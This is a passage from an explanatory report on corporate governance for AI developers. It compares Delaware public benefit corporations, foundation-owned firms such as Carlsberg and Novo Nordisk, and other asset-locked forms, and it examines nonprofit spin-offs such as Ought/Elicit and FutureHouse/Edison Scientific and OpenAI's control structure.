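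Cook wrote that a plaintiff must allege that directors failed to inform themselves about the three interests. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) notes that a director might therefore defeat the claim by showing that they had looked into any one of them. If later courts adopted that reading, very little of the balancing requirement would remain. The firm advises boards to consider all three interests and record that they have done so. Delaware's Supreme Court could also take a different view of the whole question.

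### A decision to release or delay a model

Suppose that Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company from earlier sections, is now a PBC whose charter names the safe development of AI as its public benefit. It has finished a model that should bring in $50 million a month. Its safety team wants four more months to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Waiting would cost about $200 million in revenue, and a rival would probably launch first.

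The directors read the safety team's report, the sales forecast and an outside expert's assessment of the risk. They discuss how release and delay would each affect investors, users, people whom a misused model could harm, and the charter's purpose. Then they vote to delay. An investor with 3% of the shares sues over the lost revenue. The safe harbour should protect the directors, because they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and got something of real value in return for the lost revenue.

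Now suppose the same directors read the same documents, hold the same discussion and vote to release. They judge that the existing safeguards are good enough, that users will benefit, and that the revenue will pay for better safety research. A different investor with 3%, who cares more about safety, sues. The safe harbour should protect the directors just as well. The judge would not ask which decision was wiser or did more for the charter's purpose.

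The directors would be at greater legal risk if they had refused to look at the safety team's findings, because the decision might then not count as informed. They could also lose their legal protection if one of them stood to receive a personal payment on the release date and voted anyway. Both are faults in how the board reached its decision, so a board that took reasonable care over the process could give safety very little weight and still be protected from a lawsuit.

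If Lantern were an ordinary company, its directors could easily defend the decision to release. Weiss argues that they could also easily defend a delay if they could present it as good for shareholders in the long run. They would have difficulty if they wanted to delay even though they thought the delay would never pay for itself, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting shareholders. A PBC's directors can record their actual reason for such a delay in the minutes.

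The difference is larger when the company is for sale. Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion for Lantern and plans to cut the safety team, while another offers $45 billion and will keep it. The board of an ordinary company that had decided to sell control would normally have to take the $50 billion. Lantern's board could accept the lower offer if it had properly considered all three interests. According to Morrison Foerster, some lawyers call PBC status a "sweet pill" because it lets directors turn down a higher bidder that does not support the mission. They do not have to do so, and the safe harbour would probably also protect them if they sold to the highest bidder.

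### Is a duty that hardly anyone can enforce worth having?

The Grunin Center reports that critics of OpenAI's restructuring fear the PBC form provides no enforceable way to hold a company to its mission. The text of Delaware's law largely supports them. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, and most shareholders in a large private company own too little to do so. Those who own enough must overcome the safe harbour, and even then the directors will often owe no damages. The board itself reports on how well the company pursues its mission, and if the board proposes ending the company's PBC status, shareholders with a majority of the votes can approve it.

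Defenders of the form can reply that it mainly serves to permit decisions that the directors of an ordinary company would find hard to justify. The judge Leo Strine made a version of this argument in a 2014 article that Cook cites. He regarded freedom from *Revlon* as one of the most important consequences of the Delaware law, because a board bound by *Revlon* cannot ask which bidder would be the most responsible owner. On this view, the safe harbour is useful because it protects directors from shareholders who want more profit, which is the pressure that founders with a public purpose usually expect.

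A dispute in early 2026 fits this reply quite well. The US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts that would have given the department wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused, over what it saw as protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed, with an additional restriction. A law that mainly gives permission would allow both decisions, and the Grunin Center concludes that the PBC form, which the two companies share, did not constrain them in this case.

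The reply seems correct as an account of what the statute does, but accepting it means accepting much of what the critics say. Permission to put safety ahead of profit helps directors who already want to do so, but has little effect on those who don't. It therefore matters a great deal who appoints the directors. In a PBC, the shareholders appoint them unless the charter gives that power to someone else.

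Founders can also use the charter to make the duty stricter. They can remove the protection from damages in section 365(c), require annual public reports against an independent standard, and restore the two-thirds vote for leaving PBC status. OpenAI Group's charter holds safety decisions to a stricter rule than the balancing requirement. The Grunin Center thinks a PBC's effectiveness depends heavily on charter provisions like these, so assessing one requires reading its charter as well as knowing its legal form.

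## How does a foundation-owned company differ from a charity and an ordinary company?

An industrial foundation is a non-profit that holds a controlling stake in an otherwise ordinary company. Founders who doubt that future shareholders will appoint suitable directors can give the deciding votes to such a foundation. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set one up in 1876, and it still controls Carlsberg. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies.

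Like a charity, the foundation that controls the company has no owners. Under Danish law, founders cannot take back the shares they give it. The company can sell shares and pay dividends like an ordinary company, but its investors cannot outvote the foundation.

An industrial foundation need not be charitable, however. Danish law does not require it to give away any of the company's profits. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, has a charter that puts the continuation and development of the company first, and the foundation supports good causes from the profits once that aim is met. According to the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School, owning a business can itself count as an unselfish purpose if it benefits customers or employees. The structure therefore protects whatever purpose the founder wrote down, which is often the survival of the company. An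 AI developer owned by a foundation with a charter like Hempel's would be safe from a takeover but would have no special duty to be careful with its models.

### Carlsberg's foundation

The Carlsberg Foundation held 29.63% of Carlsberg's share capital and 77.25% of the votes at the end of 2024, according to its *Asset management & investments* (2025). The foundation has five directors. Under its rules of procedure (2025), the Danish members of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elect the directors from among themselves for five-year terms, whereas most industrial foundations' boards choose their own successors.

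These academics do not run the brewery. Two of them sit on Carlsberg's supervisory board, alongside six independent members and five elected by employees. All five academics used to join the board automatically, but the foundation decided in 2020 to end that practice.

The foundation receives dividends in proportion to its share of Carlsberg's capital, which is almost 30%, and other investors get the rest. The foundation's directors receive only fixed fees, which the Academy approves. According to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Our purposes* (2025), the charter assigns 8% of its funding to the Carlsberg Research Laboratory and 13% to the Tuborg Foundation. A history museum receives what its budget requires, and the remainder pays for basic research. In 2025 the foundation granted DKK 1,026 million (about $160 million), nearly three-quarters of it for basic research. The board must also consider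 each year whether to keep some money back to maintain the foundation's capital.

The charter tells the foundation to use its influence so that the breweries aim, "regardless of immediate profit", to perfect the art of making beer. But it has changed a good deal on how much of the company the foundation must own. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024) gives the history:

| Year | What the charter required or allowed |
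|---|---|
| 1970 | The foundation must own at least 51% of the share capital |
| 2000 | In certain circumstances, the brewing business may join a structure that the foundation influences but does not control |
| 2007 | The foundation must own more than 25% of the capital and hold at least 51% of the votes |
| 2013 | The foundation must hold at least 51% of the votes, with no minimum for capital |

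The foundation made the 2007 and 2013 changes so that Carlsberg could raise money by issuing shares without the foundation having to buy its proportion of them. Carlsberg used the first change in 2008, when it and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation's board, the Academy and the Danish Business Authority must all approve any amendment to the charter, which makes it harder to amend than a Delaware charity's. All three still agreed to loosen the rules when the company wanted more capital, though the foundation has always kept its voting majority.

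### Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Zeiss

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. At the end of 2024 it had about 28.1% of the capital and 77.1% of the votes, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership*. Its share of the votes is larger because Novo Nordisk's A shares, which are not traded, carry ten times as many votes as its B shares.

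A company can raise far more money by issuing shares if its foundation has to keep a minimum share of the votes rather than a minimum share of the capital. Suppose a company has 100 shares, made up of 24 A shares with ten votes each and 76 B shares with one vote each. A foundation that owns all the A shares and four B shares has 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes (244 of 316). The company could issue another 171 B shares to investors before the foundation lost its majority. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation has also decided to keep at least 25.5% of the capital. Under that rule, the company in this example could issue only nine new B shares unless the foundation bought some of them.

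The duty to keep control also exposes the foundation to financial losses. Novo Holdings' total assets fell by 34% in 2025, to DKK 694 billion, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped (Fierce Biotech, *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*, 2026). An ordinary investor could have sold its shares earlier or spread its money more widely.

German founders have arranged votes and money in other ways. At the engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the capital but no votes. A separate body, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, has about 93% of the votes and almost no capital. The charity therefore receives most of the dividends, while people with business experience make the decisions. The Carl Zeiss Foundation is the sole owner of the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its charter forbids it to sell shares in either. Zeiss has still brought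 in outside shareholders by listing a subsidiary, the medical technology company Carl Zeiss Meditec.

### Why foundation directors might be patient, or complacent

Economists usually expect managers to perform well when their pay depends on profit, shareholders can vote them out, and a buyer might take over a badly run company. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that foundation directors face almost none of these pressures. The directors they studied earned just over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what listed-company directors earned. Their pay was fixed, and they rarely, if ever, owned shares in the company. They were 64 on average, so few were trying to impress a future employer. No bidder can buy the company without the foundation's consent. The Danish regulator can replace directors for gross violations of the law or the charter, but not for low profits.

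This could encourage the board to plan further ahead. A director who gains nothing from a higher share price this year has no financial reason to prefer it to a larger profit in ten years. The board can also accept a long period of losses without worrying that a bidder will take advantage of the low share price. Fixed pay may have another benefit, which Hansmann and Thomsen take from earlier work on incentives. When only some parts of a job can be measured, a bonus for those parts can lead people to neglect the others. That seems a serious problem for AI developers, because revenue is much easier to measure than accidents that did not happen.

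But the same arrangements could keep poor managers in place. If the board is complacent or too friendly with the chief executive, nobody outside it can normally remove its members. In some foundations exactly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so they supervise themselves. A foundation also has no owner who loses money when the company does badly. Draheim and Franke (2017) suggest that this may give other groups, such as employees, more influence.

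Hansmann and Thomsen's preferred explanation for the companies' success is that foundation directors identify with the founder, and come to see themselves as guardians of what he or she built. They tested a related idea on 110 Danish foundation-owned companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. Each foundation received one point for each of these features:

- it shared no more than two directors with the company
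- the company had other shareholders, whose shares were privately held
- the company had other shareholders, whose shares were publicly traded
- the foundation owned more than one company
- the foundation and the company had different addresses
- the foundation's charter had a general charitable purpose

A company cannot score on both kinds of outside shareholder, so the maximum score was five. Companies whose foundations scored higher tended to earn a higher return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns). This fitted the hypothesis that distance from the company should help directors to judge it as an owner would. The data could not show whether the directors identified more strongly with the founder or were less dependent on the company's managers.

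The result suggests that a foundation should have its own directors and offices. But it concerns differences among foundations, so it does not show whether foundation ownership is better than other kinds. It is also about profitability, not whether companies kept to a social purpose, which matters more for an AI developer with a safety mission.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Hansmann and Thomsen summarise Danish figures from 1982 to 2008, in which foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) as listed companies with dispersed or family owners. The foundation-owned companies' earnings also varied less from year to year. In 2014, Børsting and colleagues found that smaller foundation-owned companies tended to be less profitable than other companies, and larger ones more profitable.

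The German evidence is more mixed. In a 2002 study, Herrmann and Franke found that foundation-owned companies performed similarly to other companies. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compares such companies with matching family firms. The foundation-owned companies had more employees, higher revenue and more cautious financing, but their financial performance was somewhat weak.

The main study of time horizons, *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), found that foundations keep their stakes for longer than other owners, and that the companies they own borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

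Some of these results can be interpreted in more than one way. Low turnover among managers could mean that boards are patient with good managers or that they fail to remove bad ones. Longer survival is partly to be expected when owners refuse to sell, since a takeover often ends a company's separate existence. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) also disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped to pay for the research project behind the study. That is a reason to want replications by people without such funding, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

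Good returns are also weak evidence of growth. A foundation that must keep control may be reluctant to let its company issue shares, so the company may take only its most profitable opportunities and pass up others worth pursuing. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge that this could raise the average return while lowering total profit. This reluctance to issue shares would be a considerable handicap in AI, where a developer may have to spend heavily for years before it earns a profit.

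### What selection could explain

Foundation-owned companies may have been better than average from the start, because founders presumably prefer to leave a foundation in charge of a successful company. Hansmann and Thomsen think this cannot explain much, because foundations had owned half the companies in their sample for more than five decades, and an early advantage should have faded by then. Their argument is reasonable, but it does not address the companies missing from the sample. A company that failed under foundation ownership in the 1970s could not appear in data from 2003. The comparison companies had also survived, so it is hard to say which group this favours.

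A separate problem with the comparison group probably biases the results in favour of foundation ownership. Foreign buyers often acquire highly profitable Danish companies and delist them, but foundations generally refuse such offers. The group of listed companies with other owners therefore loses some of its best performers, while the foundation-owned group keeps its own.

Denmark's savings banks are a rare case of foundation-owned companies that founders did not select. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become listed companies under foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations' directors. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that these directors had no admired founder to identify with. The sample is small and the crisis hit banking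 exceptionally hard, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. Still, the banks show that a foundation does not by itself produce prudent management.

The studies provide fairly good evidence that a large, established company can do well for decades without owners who profit from it, but much weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes the success. They also provide little evidence about young companies with heavy losses, because founders typically handed over a profitable business at the end of their careers.

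### Steward ownership and the veto share

Setting up a foundation to own a whole company can be expensive, and many smaller businesses want something simpler. Campaigners in Germany promote steward ownership, in which the people who run a company hold the votes as trustees and do not treat the company as personal wealth. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum's *Einführung einer neuen Rechtsform, einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, sets out this idea.

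One common version uses a veto share, also known as a golden share. Suppose the staff of Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company from earlier sections, hold 99% of the votes but have no right to dividends. Investors hold shares that pay dividends but carry no votes. An outside foundation holds the remaining 1% of the votes and can veto any sale of the company or any change to these rules. The staff can run Lantern as they like, but they cannot sell it and keep the money. The search engine Ecosia adopted a version of this structure in 2018.

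A veto share gives a foundation much less control than the Carlsberg Foundation has over Carlsberg. The foundation can block a short list of decisions, but it cannot appoint or dismiss the board. It could stop Lantern's sale to a large technology company yet have no say in whether Lantern released an unsafe model. For the foundation to protect safety, its list would have to include safety decisions, and it would need people who could judge them.

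### The British community interest company

Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. A regulator must be satisfied that a reasonable person would think the company's activities benefit the community, and the company must report on this every year. A CIC can pay its directors, but it cannot be a charity, so it does not get a charity's tax advantages.

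The main protection in a community interest company (CIC) is the asset lock. A CIC cannot transfer assets for less than they are worth, except to another organisation with an asset lock or for the community's benefit. If it closes, any assets left after it has paid its debts and returned shareholders' original investment must go to another organisation with an asset lock. A CIC with shares may pay dividends to private investors, but these cannot exceed 35% of distributable profits. A CIC cannot convert into an ordinary company.

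This is harder to undo than PBC status in Delaware, which the board and a majority of the votes can end. It also removes most of what attracts venture investors. If Lantern were a CIC and had £100 million of profit to distribute, its investors could receive at most £35 million, and they could not share the surplus if the company closed. A small research group funded by grants and contracts might accept these limits, but a company that needs billions of pounds for computing power would struggle to.

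### Germany's proposed company with bound assets

Germany may soon have a stricter form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), or company with bound assets. Deloitte Legal's *The company with asset lock (Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen)* traces it to an academic draft from 2020. The governing parties promised it in their 2025 coalition agreement, and the justice and finance ministries (BMJV and BMF) proposed the main rules in February 2026 in their *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*.

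Under this proposal, the company would have to keep all its profits. Members could not sell or bequeath their membership, and those who left would get back no more than they had put in. Each would normally have one vote, though a founder could have extra votes or a veto. If the company closed, any surplus would go to another GmgV or to the state. Members could not later vote to remove the asset lock, and the company could not convert into another German legal form. An auditing association like those that already check cooperatives would enforce the rules.

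The ministries also want to exclude payments that depend on the company's success, including bonuses for its managers and loans whose interest rises with profit, because they think decision-makers should have no personal stake in the surplus. This rule takes the logic of the industrial foundation further than Carlsberg does, since Carlsberg can pay its outside shareholders unlimited dividends and a GmgV would pay none.

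Even supporters of the idea think this goes too far. In July, the Green party's parliamentary group put forward a motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2026). The group wants the government to introduce a bill that would allow profit-linked financing and pay, as long as investors get no votes. The Greens also oppose the periodic tax that the ministries propose as a substitute for inheritance tax.

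Opponents reject the form altogether. The think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026) argues that it would tie up capital and encourage tax avoidance. The German Bar Association objects that companies would find it harder to raise money and that a permanent lock could keep a business from the owner best able to run it (Deutscher Anwaltverein, *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, 2026). A permanent lock will also bind people in circumstances the founder did not foresee, but a lock offers little assurance if members can remove it. In early November 2026 the form was still only a government plan, according to the press release *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026).

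### Why the structure is rare in the United States

American foundations often controlled companies until 1969, when Congress restricted what tax law calls excess business holdings. Legislators worried that wealthy families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their businesses. The restriction applies only to private foundations.

The 20% limit on voting stock applies to the combined shares of the foundation and its insiders, who include large donors, their families and the foundation's managers. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift normally has five years to reduce it. After that it owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still does not sell the excess in time.

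Suppose Lantern's founder leaves 60% of its voting stock to a private foundation and her children own another 15%. The foundation can keep only 5%, because the family's shares count towards the 20% limit. It would have to sell the other 55% and would lose control of the company.

Congress added an exception in 2018 that suited Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation can now own a whole business if it meets these conditions:

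- it holds all the voting stock, and did not buy any of its stake
- the business pays the foundation all its net operating income within 120 days of the end of each tax year, after setting aside reasonable reserves
- no large donor to the foundation, or member of their family, is a director, manager, employee or contractor of the business
- most of the foundation's directors are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a large donor
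- the business has no outstanding loans to large donors or their families

The exception works for a profitable salad dressing company whose founder has died, but it would hardly work for an AI developer. Investors could hold non-voting shares, but they could expect little or no income from them because the company would have to pay its operating profit to the foundation. A founder who gave the company to the foundation could not keep working there.

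Some American organisations fall outside the rule. The Milton Hershey School Trust has kept a majority of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey for nearly a century, because tax law treats it as part of a school and not as a private foundation. When the trust explored a sale in 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it. The legal scholars Sitkoff and Klick concluded from the reaction of Hershey's share price that foundation control was inefficient. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was one episode at one company, and that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around the episode.

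The limit also does not apply to charities with broad public support, which is why the OpenAI Foundation's tax classification matters to its control of OpenAI's business. Nor does it apply to Patagonia's purpose trust or non-profit, because neither is a private foundation.

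## How can a non-profit research organisation spin off a company?

A research non-profit usually has only staff, grants and some promising software, so it has to create a company itself, whereas the foundations behind Carlsberg and Zeiss own companies that already make money. OpenAI created its commercial arm in 2019, and several much smaller laboratories have done the same since.

### Why create a company at all?

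FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems for scientific research, created a company called Edison Scientific in November 2025. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, its founders, Rodriques and White (2025), wrote that since the laboratory opened its platform that May, users had sent more requests for extra capacity than it could meet, and senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about its systems. Serving these customers meant building a product, taking payments and providing support. The founders did not think donations should pay for that, and they expected to raise money much faster from investors.

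A charity can sell things without creating a company. But it may owe tax on business unrelated to its purpose, and it can put its exemption at risk if that business grows too large.

Pay is another reason to spin off a company, because a non-profit has no shares to offer its staff. ProPublica's *Ought Inc* summarises the tax filings of Ought, a non-profit that studied how AI could help people reason. Ought's best-paid employee received about $184,000, including benefits, in the year to February 2023. An AI company could match that amount and add stock.

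### Setting a price

The non-profit first lists the assets it will transfer, such as code, trained models, data and trademarks. An independent valuer then estimates what a willing buyer would pay for them, based on the cost of rebuilding them, the prices of similar assets or the income they should produce. Employees can resign and join the new company but cannot take the non-profit's property with them.

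These methods can give very different valuations for young software. Ought's main product was Elicit, a tool that finds and summarises research papers. By February 2023 Ought had spent about $7.7 million in total, only part of it on Elicit, so a valuation based on cost would probably have come to a few million dollars. A valuation based on income would have depended on guesses about how many users would eventually pay. Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users when it became independent.

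The company can pay for the charity's software in cash, shares or licence fees. Cash is the safest for the charity, but a new company rarely has much. Shares give the charity part of any later success. With a licence, the charity keeps the software and collects a fee for its use. The fee is usually tax-free unless the charity controls more than half of the company. The charity can also write the licence to end if the company abandons the agreed purpose.

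### What 20% is worth

Suppose Lantern Research, the imaginary AI company from earlier sections, begins as a project at a charity called the Beacon Institute. Beacon transfers software worth $10 million to Lantern, a new public benefit corporation (PBC), and receives 2 million of Lantern's 10 million shares, or 20%.

Whether this is a fair price depends on what else Lantern has. If it has only the software, the whole company is worth $10 million and Beacon's shares are worth $2 million, so Beacon has given $8 million to the holders of the other 80%. For Beacon's shares to be worth $10 million, Lantern must be worth $50 million, so the other shareholders must contribute $40 million of value.

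Cash from investors clearly counts towards that sum. The founders' future work is harder to value, although software is often worth little without the people who wrote it. If the founders and investors cannot justify the full $40 million, Beacon should ask for a larger stake, or for cash or licence fees as well as the shares.

A year later, new investors pay $20 million for 3.33 million new shares, at $6 each. Lantern is now worth $80 million. The new shares dilute every earlier holder's stake by a quarter, so Beacon's falls from 20% to 15%. Beacon still has 2 million shares, now worth $12 million. If the investors had paid $3 a share for the same number of shares, Beacon's stake would still be 15%, but it would be worth $6 million.

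Even these figures may overstate what Beacon would receive, because investors' preferred shares often let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose the investors who paid $20 million have this right, and a buyer later pays $40 million for Lantern. The investors would take back their $20 million rather than a quarter of the price, which is only $10 million. Beacon owns a fifth of the ordinary shares, so it would get a fifth of the remaining $20 million. This is $4 million, or 10% of the price.

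With 15% of the shares, Beacon could still sue to enforce the balancing requirement, since a shareholder needs only 2% to do so. It could not elect a director by itself unless the charter gave it a seat. Beacon should negotiate for a seat, or for a veto over changes to Lantern's public benefit, before it hands over the software, because it will have little to bargain with afterwards.

### The rules against private benefit

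American tax law penalises a charity's insiders if they get its property too cheaply. Insiders include founders, directors and senior managers, as well as any company in which they hold more than 35% of the votes. Suppose Beacon's founders own most of Lantern, and Lantern pays only $6 million for the $10 million software. The $4 million difference is an excess benefit. Lantern must repay it with interest and pay a 25% tax of $1 million. If Lantern does not repay in time, it owes a further 200% tax of $8 million. Directors who knowingly approved the deal can also owe a smaller tax.

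A charity may benefit private parties, whether insiders or outsiders, only as a side effect of pursuing its purpose. A charity that goes further can lose its tax exemption.

Private foundations face stricter rules. They generally cannot sell property to insiders at any price, and the 20% limit on voting stock also applies to them.

### Who has to approve the deal?

Treasury regulations give a publicly supported charity and its insiders some protection if directors with no stake in the deal approve it in advance, rely on suitable evidence of value, and record their reasons at the time. The tax authority then presumes that the price was fair unless it has good evidence to the contrary. A founder who will run the new company can answer the directors' questions but must leave before they debate and vote.

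State law may add another check. A charity incorporated in California must give the attorney general 20 days' notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets outside its usual activities. The attorney general can then question the price, seek conditions or go to court. The sale of a single project may not require notice, so the independent directors are often the main safeguard.

### After the transfer

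The two organisations often still share people, names and data. If a researcher spends two days a week at Lantern while Beacon pays her whole salary, Beacon's donors are paying 40% of it for Lantern's benefit. A services agreement can require Lantern to reimburse Beacon. A trademark licence can let Lantern use Beacon's name, and let Beacon withdraw that permission if Lantern damages Beacon's reputation. People who gave data to a charity for research may not have agreed to commercial use, so Beacon has to check the terms before it shares their data. Beacon's researchers may also need a licence back from Lantern to keep using software they wrote.

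Every renewal of these agreements raises the same conflict of interest as the original sale, so Beacon will continue to need directors who have no stake in Lantern.

### Ought and Elicit

In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new PBC, and most of its staff moved there. According to Ought (2023), Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision as directors with no conflict of interest in the new company. They had advice from lawyers who specialise in non-profits, as well as an independent valuation. Ought received shares in Elicit, and the directors thought the shares' value made the sale financially prudent for Ought. Their statement does not mention the price, the size of Ought's stake or any right to appoint Elicit's directors.

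According to the tax filings, Cotton-Barratt joined the board in May 2023, four months before the announcement, and Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, stopped being its chief executive in August. He went on to run Elicit. Siviq's *Ought Inc* reproduces the filing for the year to February 2023, in which Stuhlmüller was Ought's sole member. This gave him the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on a sale of substantially all the assets. Unless Ought changed that before September, Stuhlmüller, as head of the buyer, could in principle have replaced the directors who were deciding on the price. There is no sign that he tried to, but a non-profit in this position would do better to remove such a power before negotiations start.

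The filings make it hard to tell whether Ought got a good price. In the year of the sale, its net assets fell from $5.7 million to $2.0 million, although its expenses exceeded its revenue by only $250,000. ProPublica's summary does not explain the other $3.5 million and shows nothing under sales of assets. The following year, Siviq recorded revenue of $8.2 million and expenses of $43,510. The revenue could have come from a donation, a sale of shares or a higher valuation of the stake. At the end of February 2025, Ought had almost no activity but held $10.1 million in net assets, more than at the end of any earlier year. Its directors had said that it might resume work if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

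### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

FutureHouse moved only part of its team to Edison and continued its own biology research. It describes itself as a charity with 10 to 20 people, funded mainly by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Edison now owns FutureHouse's platform, but FutureHouse fellows can use both organisations' technology.

The spin-off brought in much more money than the laboratory had been raising. Impala's *FUTURE HOUSE INC* gives FutureHouse's 2024 revenue as $4.5 million, against a budget of $9.5 million. Six weeks after the spin-off, *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025) announced a $70 million first funding round led by Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed biotech investor.

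Neither announcement gives FutureHouse's stake in Edison, the price Edison paid or any right to appoint its directors. Those terms matter because the same people are on both sides. According to Edison Scientific, Sam Rodriques is a director and the chief executive of both organisations. Edison Scientific lists Tony Kulesa as its executive director. He was a founding member of FutureHouse's board and is a partner at Pillar VC, which has backed Edison since its founding. The founders wrote that they had strict controls against self-dealing and private benefit, but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot check whether they are good.

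The founders also said in November that Edison was committed to a generous free tier. In December they offered academics and students 650 credits a month, enough for three runs of Kosmos, Edison's main research system. They described the offer as indefinite but said they could not promise to continue it forever. A charity that wants free access for scientists as part of the return for its software should make that access a condition of the transfer.

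### Mozilla and Mozilla.ai

The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, created the company Mozilla.ai in 2023 without giving up control of it. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), Mozilla promised an initial $30 million to build trustworthy, open-source AI. Digitalisation World's *Mozilla invests $30M to launch Mozilla.ai* reports that the money came through the Foundation and that one of the company's first three directors was Mark Surman, Mozilla's executive president. The other two came from Harvard and the company Credo.

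Mozilla says the Foundation owns and controls all the companies in its group. The companies are supposed to succeed financially and help fund its non-profit work. Control lets the Foundation replace a board that loses interest in the purpose. Ought could not do this with a minority stake alone. But Mozilla had to provide the first $30 million itself. Few research non-profits could afford that, and if the company fails, the charity bears the loss.

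| | Ought and Elicit | FutureHouse and Edison Scientific | Mozilla and Mozilla.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's stake | Shares; size not announced | Not announced | Owned and controlled by the Foundation |
| Parent's board rights | Not announced | Not announced; one founder is a director of both | Control, through ownership |
| Money at or soon after launch | $9 million in seed funding | $70 million in seed funding | $30 million from Mozilla |
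| What became of the parent | Almost inactive by 2025 | Continues its research | Continues to make grants and own other companies |

### Leaving without a sale

A project can also leave its parent and remain a non-profit. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a charity that Christiano founded, and became a separate non-profit in 2023. One charity can generally give assets to another for free, because the assets still serve a charitable purpose and no private owner gains. This avoids most disputes over price. However, the new organisation has no shares to offer, so it must find donors or paying clients.

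Other research groups start inside a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations and often employs staff on a project's behalf. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, began this way in 2023, with Rethink Priorities as its sponsor. If such a group wants to become a PBC, its founders can set up the company and hire the staff, but anything the sponsor owns remains charitable property, so the company has to pay a fair price for it, as Lantern did. Unspent donations normally stay with the sponsor or go to another charity, and donations to the PBC are not tax-deductible.

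### Is it a good use of donors' money?

The main argument for a spin-off is that a company can raise money faster than a charity, which should bring a useful tool to more scientists sooner. Elicit raised $9 million in one round, while Ought's donors gave about $14.6 million over the seven years to February 2024. Shares can also keep a team together. Researchers who cannot get equity can resign and start a competitor, which would leave the charity with software that nobody maintains and no stake in what they build next.

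Critics can reply that donors paid for the risky early work and private investors now own much of the result. The charity's shares compensate it for its property, but not for the loss of its researchers. In July 2023, less than three months before the sale, the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) announced a $358,000 general support grant to Ought. It described two activities, building Elicit and researching how to supervise AI systems' reasoning as well as their answers. Elicit had a clear future at the new company, but the supervision research had no obvious customer, and Ought soon had almost no staff to do it.

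That objection seems weaker for FutureHouse, which still does research that investors would be unlikely to fund, though this depends on who moved to Edison and on terms that neither organisation has published. It is also weaker if the charity's shares eventually pay for new research. Ought's $10.1 million could fund several years of work at its old rate of spending, but Ought had not resumed work by February 2025. Donors can ask for protection in the grant agreement, such as notice before any sale or a promise that the charity will spend the proceeds on the research they meant to support.

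## How does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI's business?

A charity now called the OpenAI Foundation holds a special share that lets it appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that sells ChatGPT, even though it owns less than a quarter of the company's ordinary shares. Two state attorneys general negotiated the terms and announced the results, so they are much clearer than those at Ought and FutureHouse, which have published little about what control, if any, they kept over the companies they created.

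### From charity to public benefit corporation

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the charity created a commercial arm to raise money from investors. The investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. The charity also managed the commercial arm, so the charity's board had the final say over the whole business.

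On 17 November 2023 the board used that authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Employees and investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated the negotiations. Altman returned on 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but staff could resign and investors could stop investing, and control of a company without staff or investment would have been of little use to the charity.

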